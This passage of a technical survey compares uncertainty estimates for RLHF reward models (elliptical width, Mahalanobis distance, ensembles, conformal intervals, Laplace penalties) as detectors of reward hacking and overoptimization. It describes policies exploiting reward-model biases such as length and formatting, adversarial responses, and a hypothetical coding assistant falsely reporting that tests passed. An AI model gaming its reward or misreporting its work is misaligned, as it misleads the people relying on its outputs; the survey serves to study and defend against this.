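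*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives two reasons why detection fails. First, the features may not distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs. In one example, the two overlapped so much that the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Second, the features may contain the difference, but irrelevant features may obscure it. For vision transformers, a type of image model, selecting the useful directions with knowledge of the right answer improved detection more than two refined versions of the distance did.

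Irrelevant features could explain much of what Miao and colleagues saw. Suppose the features are normally distributed and hacked responses differ from ordinary ones by six standard deviations in a single direction. This adds 36 to their average squared distance. With 128 features, the squared distances of ordinary responses have a standard deviation of 16, and a random hacked response has a larger distance than a random ordinary one 92% of the time. With 4,096 features, the standard deviation is about 90, and the figure drops to 61%. The hacked responses are equally unusual in both cases, but random variation in the additional features makes them harder to detect.

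If this is the main reason, any reward model with a narrow feature layer would do about as well, even without the compression penalty. In the 2024 paper, hacked responses remained outliers at every compression strength and layer size tested, which hints that this may be the case. Compactness also does not always help. *Don't Collapse Your Features* argues that centre loss, a training term that pulls each class's features together, makes out-of-distribution detection worse.

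*Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that the length of the feature vector varies strongly between inputs and correlates with the Mahalanobis distance, and that rescaling all vectors to the same length consistently improved detection. Rescaling would be questionable for the elliptical width, because the error from wrong weights grows with the length of the feature vector.

Even perfect detection of unfamiliar responses would not measure reward error. If a policy starts to answer in tables, a format absent from the preference data, the reward model may still score its responses correctly. The reward model can also overrate a familiar kind of response because the preference labels overrated it. An alternative is to train a detector, as in a method by Beigi and colleagues, described in the survey, that trains an auditor network on the reward model's last-layer features. Such a network can learn which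 directions are associated with hacking, whereas the Mahalanobis distance weights directions only by how much the reference responses vary along them.

### Do the results contradict each other?

In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the width in ordinary features correlated almost perfectly with the reward gap. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in ordinary features did not reliably indicate hacking. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

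| | Zhang and colleagues | Miao and colleagues, ordinary reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What the distance should predict | Gap between proxy and gold reward | GPT-4's label, hacked or not |
| Unit of comparison | Probably averages over responses | Single responses |
| Reference data | Preference data | Responses of the supervised model |
| Centred on the mean | No | No distance computed |
| Evidence | Correlations | t-SNE plot |

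Averaging alone could reconcile these results. In the example with 4,096 features, a single hacked response has a larger squared distance than an ordinary one only 61% of the time, but the average over 64 hacked responses is larger than the average over 64 ordinary ones about 99% of the time.

The targets also differ, because GPT-4 does not see the proxy reward and so labels a style of response rather than an error in the score. It labels a repetitive answer as hacked even if the score is suitably low, and may not flag a convincing false answer that scores two points too high. Some of the outliers that GPT-4 considered normal could therefore have had large reward errors, which would make it correct to separate them using the ordinary features. The 2024 paper used a gold reward model only to compare the resulting policies, and relied on GPT-4's labels to test the outliers.

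The choice of reference data matters when the supervised model's responses differ from those in the preference data. A response unlike any the supervised model writes may still resemble many in the preference data. Its Mahalanobis distance from the supervised model's responses would then be large, but its elliptical width, computed from the preference data, would be small. If the theory is right, the width would predict the reward model's error better.

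Centring is less likely to explain the conflict. If some combination of features has the same nonzero value for every response, and λ is negligible, the squared width equals (1 + D²)/n, where n is the number of responses in the reference data and D is the distance computed from the remaining features on the same data. The width and the distance then rank responses identically. They can differ substantially only if no combination of features is close to such a constant.

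The two results are compatible, but they offer little support for using the width on single responses, because the only evidence about single responses in ordinary features is negative, though weak.

### An experiment that would settle it

One experiment with a gold reward model could distinguish between these explanations. The experimenter would train three reward models on the same gold-labelled pairs: an ordinary one, one with a 128-feature layer but no compression, and one with the full bottleneck. They would then train a policy against the ordinary model and, at several levels of drift, compute each response's elliptical width and Mahalanobis distance in all three feature spaces. They would also record the ordinary model's overestimate and GPT-4's label for each response. The main results would be each measure's rank correlation with the overestimate among responses to the same prompt,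 and its AUROC for predicting the label.

If the width in ordinary features ranks the overestimates but not the labels, the conflict comes from the labels. If it ranks both, the t-SNE plot was misleading. If it ranks neither, but its average still rises with the average error, Zhang and colleagues' correlations reflect only drift over training. The second reward model would show whether any advantage of the bottleneck comes from compression or from having fewer features.

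## How ensembles and other uncertainty estimates compare

Few studies compare uncertainty estimates directly with reward error. Gleave and Irving compared ensemble disagreement with the error on individual preference pairs and found a rank correlation of at most 0.36. Pan and colleagues found that prediction intervals could identify responses with relatively small errors. Neither test involved policy drift. Most other work shows either that an estimate rises on unfamiliar inputs or that penalising it leads to a better policy.

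Both are weaker evidence, because a reward model can score an unfamiliar response correctly, and a penalty can improve a policy simply by slowing its drift. Showing that an estimate predicts the reward model's error requires comparing the two directly.

### Ensemble disagreement and error

Gleave and Irving built each ensemble member by copying a pretrained language model, replacing its final layer with a randomly initialised one, and fine-tuning the whole network on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. For each member, they dropped a random half of the pairs and doubled the weight of the rest. The models had between 117 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

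The researchers evaluated the ensemble against an oracle, a reward model trained on all the human labels. They drew new labels from the oracle's probabilities and trained the ensemble on a subset of the pairs. For each test pair, they compared the variance of the members' preference probabilities with the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's. The Spearman correlation between the variance and the divergence was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42.

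Even a perfect estimate might not do much better. If errors are normally distributed, it reaches about 0.36 when its standard deviation across pairs is roughly 40% of its mean. The result is therefore poor only if the true uncertainty varied more than that.

Sampling noise explains part of the difference between small and large ensembles. The relative error of the variance is 100% with three members and 22% with 42, according to the formula from Hahami and colleagues. Most of this noise is gone with 42 members, so adding more would probably help little, although Gleave and Irving suggest, by extrapolation, that ensembles of thousands might be good enough. They suspect the main problem is a lack of diversity, because all members start from the same pretrained model.

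Disagreement also helped little in choosing which pairs to label. Selecting 4,096 training pairs by highest disagreement gave no significant improvement over selecting them at random.

The reward models were nevertheless well calibrated. When they gave a preference a probability of 70%, it matched the human label about 70% of the time. A well-calibrated model can still be wrong about individual pairs, because calibration averages over many pairs. Suppose every member of an ensemble gives a probability of 70% for each of 1,000 pairs, but the oracle's probability is 50% for half of them and 90% for the rest. The oracle's average is also 70%, so calibration is perfect. But every member predicts a lead that is 0.85 points too large on the 50% pairs and 1.35 points too small on the 90% pairs, so the members don't disagree on any pair.

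Later results for ensembles are mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' PPO runs, disagreement among three large reward models rose with the reward gap, but on one of the two datasets, disagreement among three smaller models fell as the gap grew. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, and the models' scores for a single answer about the creators of Superman varied widely. Part of such a spread can arise because each model's scale has an arbitrary zero point. Gleave and Irving avoided this problem by measuring disagreement in preference probabilities.

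### Responses that exploit one reward model

Bukharin and colleagues used disagreement between two reward models to search for overrated responses. They trained an adversarial policy to write responses that the target model scores highly and the second model scores poorly. They kept a response if the target model scored it above the initial policy's average for that prompt and the disagreement was at least 1.96 standard deviations above its usual level.

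In the simulation with a gold model, they made four attempts on each test prompt and chose the response with the most disagreement. In every case the target scored this response above average, while its gold score was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. They also attacked public reward models, and human judges confirmed 79% of the attacks on Nemotron-4-340B, 83% on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B and all of those on Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. Nemotron-4-340B gave high scores to text without punctuation, and the Skywork model gave them to responses that only repeated the prompt.

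Extreme disagreement and a high proxy reward are therefore a good sign of an overestimate when they occur together. This fits the correlation of −0.70 between disagreement and gold reward on adversarial responses. The target's scores were similar for ordinary and adversarial responses, so low gold scores among the adversarial ones indicate overestimates.

However, when Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy, one not trained to seek disagreement, for three times the number of steps that gave the best performance, only 1.3% of its responses to test prompts met the same strict criterion. Many of the others were good answers with minor quirks, such as excessive formatting. On responses from the initial policy, the correlation between disagreement and gold reward was only −0.05. Disagreement may therefore work best on failures that ordinary drift rarely produced in these experiments.

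The researchers also added about 1,000 of the adversarial responses to the preference data as rejected answers and retrained the reward model. Policies could then train for about three times as many steps without reward hacking, though the whole procedure took three times as much computation. This is evidence that disagreement can help repair a reward model, but it does not show how well disagreement tracks error during training.

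### Conformal prediction intervals

Pan and colleagues trained a reward model on numerical ratings instead of preference pairs. For each response, it predicts several quantiles of the rating. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the value that the rating should stay below 90% of the time. The training loss for this quantile is 0.9 per point when the prediction is too low and 0.1 per point when it is too high. The average loss is lowest when 10% of the ratings exceed the prediction.

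Conformal calibration turns the quantiles into an interval in three steps:

1. For each response in a held-out calibration set, find the smallest number m of adjacent gaps between quantiles that covers its actual rating, always using the narrowest block of m gaps.
2. Choose the smallest m that is sufficient for about 90% of these responses.
3. Use that m for every new response. The width of the resulting interval is the uncertainty estimate.

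The interval has at least a 90% probability of covering a new response's rating if that response is exchangeable with the calibration responses. This average guarantee holds even if the reward model is poor, but the intervals are then wide.

The intervals also measure something different from the elliptical width. If people disagree about a kind of answer, its interval should stay wide as more data is collected, but its elliptical width would shrink. If the data hardly covers a kind of answer, nothing in the training objective makes its interval wide.

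To test the intervals, Pan and colleagues measured the mean absolute error on the half of the test responses that each method considered most certain. On HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, the error was 0.423 for their method and 0.509 for an ensemble. A reward model without an uncertainty estimate had an error of 0.595 on a random half. On UltraFeedback, the errors were 0.461, 0.507 and 0.832, in the same order.

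This is direct evidence about error, but each method makes its own predictions, so a more accurate model could win even if its uncertainty ranked errors no better. Dividing each method's error on the more certain half of responses by its error on all responses would separate ranking ability from overall accuracy.

The coverage guarantee weakens when the policy drifts. Suppose the intervals cover 92.1% of plain answers but only 50% of heavily formatted ones, which make up 5% of the calibration set, so overall coverage is 90%. If the policy learns to format 60% of its answers heavily, coverage falls to 67%, even though no interval has changed. It can fall further if the policy also favors formatted answers that the reward model overestimates.

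One remedy is to give more weight to calibration responses that the new policy is more likely to produce. A developer can compute each weight by dividing the response's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. But at a KL divergence of 10 nats, a typical response from the new policy is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely under that policy as under the old one. The calibration set would then need tens of thousands of responses to contain even a few that resemble the new policy's. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift may make their method less reliable. They propose giving uncertain responses less influence in policy training, but their experiments use only fixed datasets.

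### Reward distributions on unfamiliar inputs

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to output a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. The probability that response 1 beats response 2 is the average of σ(z), where z is normally distributed with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂². Training fits both outputs by maximizing the likelihood of the observed preferences.

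A single comparison can't separate the two outputs, because a two-point lead with a variance of 7.6 gives the same win probability, about 73%, as a one-point lead with no variance. The learned s therefore depends on how the network generalises from one response to another.

Sun and colleagues do not use s directly as the uncertainty. They use the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of many other responses. For two responses, the overlap is

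√(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²))).

It is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that are far apart.

One study compared its average uncertainty estimate on familiar chat questions with that on five other datasets, which covered mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese. The estimate was higher on the unfamiliar datasets, whereas the disagreement among five ordinary reward models was similar across all the datasets. However, the estimate depends on how much responses within the same dataset overlap. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every Japanese answer, those answers overlap heavily even if s is no larger than usual. The test therefore can't distinguish greater uncertainty from a smaller spread of scores.

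The same property is a problem under optimisation. Suppose most responses have μ = 0 and s = 1. A typical response then has an average overlap close to 1, while an outlier with μ = 4 and s = 1 has an overlap of only 0.14. With Sun and colleagues' penalty weight of 10, the typical response loses about 10 points and the outlier 1.4. Raising the outlier's s would increase its overlap to at most about 0.54, so a spuriously high score would still receive the smaller penalty.

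The estimate nevertheless led to a better policy. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO reached a best win rate against GPT-4o of 54.7% with the penalty, compared with 49.1% with an ordinary reward model and at most 50.3% with three ways of combining five models. The win rate with the penalty peaked at step 960 instead of step 640. An estimate can apparently improve a policy even if its formula favours some of the responses a developer would most want to penalise.

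Banerjee and colleagues used the variance of an ensemble to adjust the KL penalty, so that it penalizes the policy more for moving towards responses on which the reward models disagree. They trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO, and the gold reward varied less from run to run with the adjusted penalty. They also prove that such a policy is no more likely than an ordinary one to end up worse than the initial policy, if the reward errors are independent and normal with known variances. But the proof keeps the adjusted policy within a region no larger than the ordinary policy's, and a policy that can move less also has less room to get worse.

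### Penalties in best-of-n sampling

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, estimated uncertainty about adapters, small trainable matrices that developers add to a frozen network to fine-tune it cheaply. A Laplace approximation treats the plausible adapter weights as normally distributed around the fitted ones. Their covariance matrix Σ is the inverse of the curvature of the training loss plus a multiple of the identity. The variance of a response's reward is then

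gᵀΣg,

where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights. It shows how much a small change in each weight would alter the score.

The elliptical width is nearly a special case of this estimate. If only the weights of the final linear layer are uncertain, g is the feature vector e(x, y), and the square root of the variance is the width computed from feature differences, except that pairs whose outcome is hard to predict get more weight. Yang and colleagues also include adapters in earlier layers, so their estimate allows for uncertainty about the features.

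The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 70-million-parameter proxy, with 12,500 responses sampled for each of 1,000 prompts. With the ordinary proxy, the gold reward of the selected response fell when it was selected from a large number of responses. Subtracting a multiple of the variance or standard deviation from the proxy's reward substantially reduced this overoptimization. Applying the method to every member of an ensemble worked better than using the ensemble alone.

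Yang and colleagues also found that the penalty grew with the KL divergence, which they took as a sign that the uncertainty estimates were working. This growth is only a trend in averages, like the rising widths in Zhang and colleagues' runs.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured how familiar a response is to the reward model by training a small network to reproduce the model's hidden features on typical responses. The network's squared error should be larger on unusual responses, so they subtracted it from the reward. The method needs no preference labels beyond those used to train the reward model.

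Their theory is closely related to the elliptical width, U. Suppose the training features lie in a subspace V, and let e_⊥ be the component of a response's feature vector orthogonal to V. In the simplified linear version, the squared prediction error is approximately ‖e_⊥‖², and λU² also approaches ‖e_⊥‖² as λ goes to zero. Both estimates then measure how far a response extends into directions with no training data, but the width also distinguishes well-covered from poorly covered directions within V.

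In this setting, Yu and colleagues prove that the gap between the selected response and the best available one stays bounded as n grows, whereas with ordinary best-of-n it keeps growing. The proof assumes that the true reward does not depend on the uncovered directions. If it did, the penalty would also discard good responses.

In the experiments, a 3-billion-parameter language model answered school math problems from GSM8K, and a correct final answer counted as gold reward. The table shows the accuracy of the answer selected from 512, on GSM8K and on two harder sets that the small network was not trained on.

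| Basis for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Familiarity only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward altogether worked best. An uncertainty penalty could not fully compensate for such a poor reward model.

Part of the gain comes from catching formatting errors. The prompts required the final answer in a specific format, and Yu and colleagues note that some responses gave the right answer in the wrong format. Their penalty tends to reject such responses because typical ones use the required format. Rejecting them is useful in practice, but easier than recognising a well-formatted solution with a mistake in the reasoning.

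Predicting the outputs of a randomly initialised network gave a best accuracy of 74.9% with 512 responses, whereas predicting the reward model's features gave 81.0% in the same comparison. Learned features therefore seem to contain useful information about which responses to avoid, which is encouraging for the width. But the predictors that reproduced the features of typical responses most accurately led to lower final accuracy, perhaps because they also reproduced the features of unusual responses well.

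### Uncertain weights and different features

The elliptical width U and ensemble disagreement can measure the same thing. Suppose many reward models share the same features, and each fits its final weights to a fresh set of labels for the same pairs. If most pairs are close calls and U is computed from feature differences, the variance of the models' scores is about 4U² in large samples. The width then gives the result of a very large last-layer ensemble without the sampling noise.

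An ensemble is less informative when its members share both features and labels. Logistic regression with a small penalty on the weights has a single best solution, so fully trained members would all agree. This may be why last-layer ensembles brought only limited improvements to best-of-n sampling in earlier work that Yang and colleagues cite, while ensembles of adapters did about as well as ensembles of full models.

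Ensemble members that learn their own features can also disagree because their features capture different information. For example, one model's features may record whether a citation is real while another's do not, so the two models can give different scores to an answer with an invented citation. A width computed from features that omit this information cannot reflect the difference. The additional signal depends on how much the members differ, and errors they all share produce no disagreement.

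Bukharin and colleagues' attacks suggest that separately developed reward models can have quite different faults. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, and attacks on the Skywork model transferred only weakly. This is partly because the search favoured responses that a second model scored poorly. Still, combining models from different developers might help more than adding ensemble members with the same pretraining.

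A Laplace approximation over adapters falls between the last-layer width and a full ensemble in the uncertainty it covers. It accounts for small changes to the features of one fitted model, but not for the entirely different features that another training run might produce.

### Evidence for each estimate

The table lists the main results alongside those for the width. None of these studies compares the width with another estimate on individual responses from a drifting policy, so they cannot show which estimate best predicts reward error.

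| Estimate | Test | Level of drift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptical width (Zhang and colleagues) | Pearson correlation with reward gap, probably for averages | 1,500 PPO steps without a KL penalty | 0.984 and 0.994 |
| Ensemble disagreement (Gleave and Irving) | Spearman correlation with error on single pairs | None | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Disagreement of two models (Bukharin and colleagues) | Pearson correlation with gold reward | None | −0.05 |
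| Disagreement of two models (Bukharin and colleagues) | Pearson correlation with gold reward | Policy trained to exploit one model | −0.70 |
| Conformal interval (Pan and colleagues) | Mean absolute error on the more certain half of HelpSteer | None | 0.423, against 0.509 for an ensemble |
| Overlap of reward distributions (Sun and colleagues) | Average uncertainty by dataset | Five unfamiliar datasets, no policy training | Higher than on familiar chat data |
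| Overlap of reward distributions (Sun and colleagues) | Best win rate against GPT-4o | PPO, peak at step 960 | 54.7%, against 49.1% without the penalty |
| Ensemble variance (Banerjee and colleagues) | Spread of gold reward across 80 policies | PPO | Smaller than with ordinary PPO |
| Laplace variance over adapters (Yang and colleagues) | Gold reward of the selected response | Best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses | Less overoptimization |
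| Feature prediction error (Yu and colleagues) | Accuracy of the selected answer on GSM8K | Best of 512 | 81.1%, against 71.5% without the penalty |

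## Why widths can stay small while errors grow

A small elliptical width means that the preference data covered the directions in which a response's features point. The score can still be wrong if biased labels gave one of those directions the wrong weight, or if the features omit whatever makes one response better than another. Optimisation also favours responses that the reward model overrates, even if their widths are no larger than those of other responses. Comparing several reward models does not expose these errors if all the models learned them from the same data.

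### Wrong weights in well-covered directions

Suppose one feature measures a response's quality and another its length, and length has no value in itself. The true weights are then (1, 0). If labellers tend to favour long answers, the reward model might learn (1, 0.5) instead. Let the preference data cover both features equally well, with M_D = 1001·I. A response with features (1, t) then has an error of 0.5t and a width of √((1 + t²)/1001).

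| t | Error | Width | Error divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 11 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.13 | 15 |

The width ranks the two responses correctly but greatly understates the errors. If label noise were the only cause and feature differences gave the same matrix, typical errors would be about twice the width, or 0.09 and 0.26. Ten times as many labels from the same people would reduce the first width to 0.014 but leave the error at 0.5. Computing the width from feature differences fixes the problem in the earlier example, where both responses share a feature, but it does not help here, because these labels contain wrong information about the weight on length.

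This cause is mostly absent from experiments with a gold reward, because the same gold model labels the pairs and defines the true reward. The high correlations in Zhang and colleagues' runs therefore give little evidence of how the width behaves when labellers are biased.

People tend to rate longer responses higher. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. Among responses to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more points, after adjusting for the model that wrote the response and other features. The same increase in similarity to the prompt was associated with only 3.69 more points. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual, but the density of numbers and names had almost no association with perceived factuality.

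Some of this preference for length may be legitimate. In written feedback, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and only 7% asked for shorter ones. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones. But even a small weight on length in the reward model can cause large errors if the policy keeps making its answers longer.

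Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems. For each problem, they compared an incorrect answer with a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and with a verbose correct answer (477 words on average). A reward model without a length bias would prefer the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. The oldest of the five favoured verbosity. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalised verbosity and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one. The weight on length can therefore be wrong in either direction.

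Much of this bias lay along one direction p in the last-layer features, which Fein and colleagues estimated from the average difference between verbose and concise answers. They removed each response's component along p. With a linear last layer, the corrected score is

φᵀ(e − (pᵀe)p) = φᵀe − (φᵀp)(pᵀe),

which is the same as setting the weight along p to zero. In the oldest model, this lowered the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 on a separate benchmark. Nobody computed widths for these models, but preference data usually contains responses of many lengths, so its coverage of p is probably good. A width computed from the original features would be the same before and after the correction.

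Other uncertainty estimates have the same weakness. When Sun and colleagues reversed preference labels, their uncertainty-aware reward model became more confident as the share of reversed labels rose, because it learned the reversed preference. With fixed features, the elliptical width would not change, since it does not depend on the labels.

### Features of fixed length

In the example above, ranking the responses by width gave the correct order only because the feature vector gets longer as t grows. If the reward model rescales every feature vector to length one, the width is 1/√1001, or 0.032, for every response, so it contains no information about the error. The error is 0.5t/√(1 + t²), which rises from 0 at t = 0 to 0.35 at t = 1 and 0.49 at t = 4, and approaches 0.5 for very large t.

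Reward models built on LLaMA in the usual way rescale each feature vector to the same root mean square before the last layer, then multiply each feature by a learned constant. The width of a response therefore depends mainly on the direction of its feature vector, and it has a maximum however far the policy drifts. A response that takes a familiar habit to an extreme may have about the same width as one that shows the habit only mildly.

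### Finding and correcting a wrong weight

Comparing answers that differ in just one attribute, like Fein and colleagues' concise and verbose answers, is a good way to check for a wrong weight. In a simulation, an experimenter can also test whether any attribute predicts the signed error among responses of similar width.

A developer could collect new labels to correct these errors, but the width is a poor guide to which responses need them. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) considers a classifier with two inputs, one that determines the correct label and one that only correlates with it in the training data. A classifier that relies on the second input is confident but wrong in a large region. If a developer requests labels for the most uncertain points, the labels go to points the classifier already gets right. The same happens with Bayesian logistic regression, whose uncertainty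 is closely related to the last-layer width.

Labels on the policy's own high-scoring outputs are more useful because those outputs are extreme, which makes each label very informative. Suppose the policy has reached t = 4, and careful judges see no difference in quality between (1, 4) and (1, 0). The two differ by 4 along the length feature, so each comparison adds 16 to the coverage of that direction. About 63 comparisons would count as much as all the old data in that direction and would roughly halve the learned weight, from 0.5 to 0.25. But if the original labellers judge these pairs by their original standards, their labels will confirm the weight of 0.5.

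Removing the direction p needs few labels, but it works only if the direction contains little useful information. Fein and colleagues found that five reward models favoured agreeing with the user in 24% to 63% of cases when the user suggested a wrong answer to a question they could otherwise judge correctly. Removing a direction could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

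Removing one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty for length from its reward. With the largest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy from the initial policy's levels.

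A likely reason is that expressions of doubt add words and reward models score them lower. In Fein and colleagues' tests, reward model accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer included such an expression. Confident answers are common in preference data, so widths would probably not have revealed the new problem.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed test set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the true reward is known for every test response. Their proof constructs four cases that differ only in the initial policy and have identical test results, but optimisation leads to a different outcome in each. They recommend optimising a policy against the corrected reward and measuring other attributes of its outputs, such as confidence and agreement with the user. This can reveal a shift only in the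 attributes that are measured.

### Different responses with the same features

Two responses with the same last-layer features get the same score and the same width. Suppose a coding assistant reports in two responses that all tests passed, but it ran the tests in only one of them. If the features reflect only the report, both responses get the same score. If their gold rewards differ by g, that score is off by at least g/2 on one of them, so with gold rewards of 2 and −2, at least one error is 2 or more. The width can still be close to zero, because the preference data may contain thousands of such reports.

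Two responses with similar feature vectors have similar widths. By the triangle inequality, their widths differ by at most the width of the difference between the vectors.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calls the resulting part of the training loss the embedding loss. Suppose judges prefer response A to response C 90% of the time, and B to C 50% of the time. If A and B have the same features, the model must make the same prediction for both, and if they are equally common, the best prediction is 70%. This raises the average loss by about 0.10 per comparison, compared with a loss of 0.69 for random guessing. More labels cannot remove this increase.

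In image classifiers, a related failure is called feature collapse. According to *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), a network may map unfamiliar inputs to regions of feature space that familiar inputs occupy, so distances in that space no longer indicate uncertainty. This can happen because training does not preserve information that is useless for predicting the labels. When a reward model maps two responses to the same features, the worse one may be easier for the policy to produce. The policy can then drift towards it without any change in score or width.

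Fine-tuning compresses the features of reward models. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) measured the angle between the last-layer features of chosen and rejected responses in 799 pairs. The angle was 27.6° in the original language model and 3.5° to 4.0° after reward-model training, with both harmful preference data and harmless data about politeness. The distance between two vectors of equal length is about 48% of that length at 27.6° and 7% at 4°.

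The smaller angle does not prove that the models lost information, because all responses may share one large component while the small remainder still separates good from bad. The elliptical width gives more weight to directions with little variation, so it could respond to the remainder unless the variation there is so small that λ makes up most of the coverage.

Evidence from maths problems also suggests partial merging. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, found that reward models that score step-by-step solutions gave nearly the same scores when the question was removed from their input. Without selection, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 64.4% of problems on average across four benchmarks. Choosing the best of 16 solutions with a reward model raised this to 66.5%, or to 66.1% when the reward model received only the solutions.

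But swapping the questions or changing the numbers in them affected the scores more, so the features contain some information about whether a solution fits its question. Many solutions also restate the problem, which makes the question partly redundant. These reward models learned to predict correctness rather than human preferences, so the result may not apply to the models that Zhang and colleagues studied.

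High accuracy does not rule out collapsed features. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) shows this on a simple two-class dataset, where networks perform equally well although one has collapsed features. A better check uses pairs of responses that differ only in an important attribute, such as whether the assistant ran the tests. An experimenter can train a small classifier to predict this attribute from the last-layer features. If it fails but the same kind of classifier succeeds on an earlier layer, the reward model has discarded the information.

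One remedy is to constrain the network so that distances between features stay roughly proportional to distances between inputs:

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂).

Here f(x) is the feature vector of input x, d is a distance between inputs, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound prevents different inputs from having the same features. In image experiments, *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that such constraints reduced feature collapse, but training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent it. Most of the benefit came from residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Language models already have these connections, so the constraint may add less for reward models.

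Choosing d is also harder for text, because inserting "not" hardly changes a sentence by most measures but reverses its meaning. Preserving more information also has risks. In one of the image experiments, making the network encode colour lowered its performance on digits with unfamiliar colours.

For reward models, it may be more practical to retrain the whole network, including its features, on labelled pairs that differ in the missing attribute. If the features then separate the responses, the width can at least become large where the preference data hardly covered the difference. This requires labellers who can recognise the difference. The tradeoff in the 2026 paper's title also limits this approach, because features that separate every response can expose cyclic preferences that no single score can represent.

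### Selection among candidates

Selection can produce large errors even if the labels are unbiased and the features are complete. Suppose n equally good responses have the same width, and their score errors are independent and normal with mean zero. The response with the highest score is the one with the largest positive error. The table gives its average overestimate in standard deviations, along with two consequences for calibration.

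| Candidates | Average overestimate of the winner | Share of winners inside a 90% interval | Multiplier needed to cover all candidates with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 60% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | Almost none | 3.9 |

An interval of 1.645 standard deviations on either side covers a random response's error 90% of the time. The winner's error stays below the upper limit only if all n errors do, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. Widths that are perfectly calibrated on random responses can therefore fail on almost every winner chosen from 100. The winner is not exchangeable with the random responses because its error helped it win.

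A uniform bound covers all candidates at once, so it covers the winner. The last column shows that this requires only a moderately larger multiplier. The confidence region from the theory section covers every possible response, whatever n is, but its multiplier includes the factor √d.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, extend the result to candidates of different quality. If errors have variance v and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the winner's expected overestimate is at most √(2v log K) for K candidates, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. This bound is 2.1 standard deviations for 10 candidates, 3.0 for 100 and 3.7 for 1,000. The expected gap in quality between the best candidate and the winner is at most twice this bound. Their proof does not require the candidates' errors to be independent.

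The bound also applies when the search adapts to earlier scores, but only if the distribution of errors stays within the same limits given everything found so far. Policy training probably violates this condition. Once the policy has found a style that the reward model overrates, later responses in that style have the same overestimate, so their errors no longer average zero.

A penalty on the width lowers every score by the same amount when all widths are equal, so it can help only when widths differ. If five of ten equally good candidates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.4 and the other five have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, one of the first five gets the highest score about nine times in ten. A penalty proportional to the width would counteract this.

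A developer can check for this problem by running the same search on held-out prompts and comparing the winners' errors with their widths. The developer can then set the multiplier k from these winners instead of from random responses. That k is valid only for the same policy and the same amount of search, and it does not identify a better candidate. Fresh human labels on the winner give an estimate of its quality without the selection effect, but using those labels to choose among many winners reintroduces it.

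A guarantee can also require far more data than developers have. Afrin and Shihab derived a bound on the winner's error that doesn't assume errors are normally distributed, and tested it on maths problems with 80 pairs of responses. The estimated error variance was typically about 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, which made the bounds too wide to rule anything out. A useful bound would have needed about 100,000 pairs.

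### Errors that several reward models share

Scoring the winner with a second reward model helps only if the second model makes different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* tested ensembles of five reward models from separate pretraining runs. These ensembles did better than both single models and ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining. But the policy still found responses that all five members overrated.

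On prompts for a helpful assistant, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. In a summarisation task, summaries became twice as long. When the reward measured faithfulness to the source, summaries became short and left out numbers.

According to the researchers, ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. This explanation doesn't apply to the elliptical width, which does take distance from the training data into account. The width might have risen for the unusually long summaries if their feature vectors were longer or pointed in new directions.

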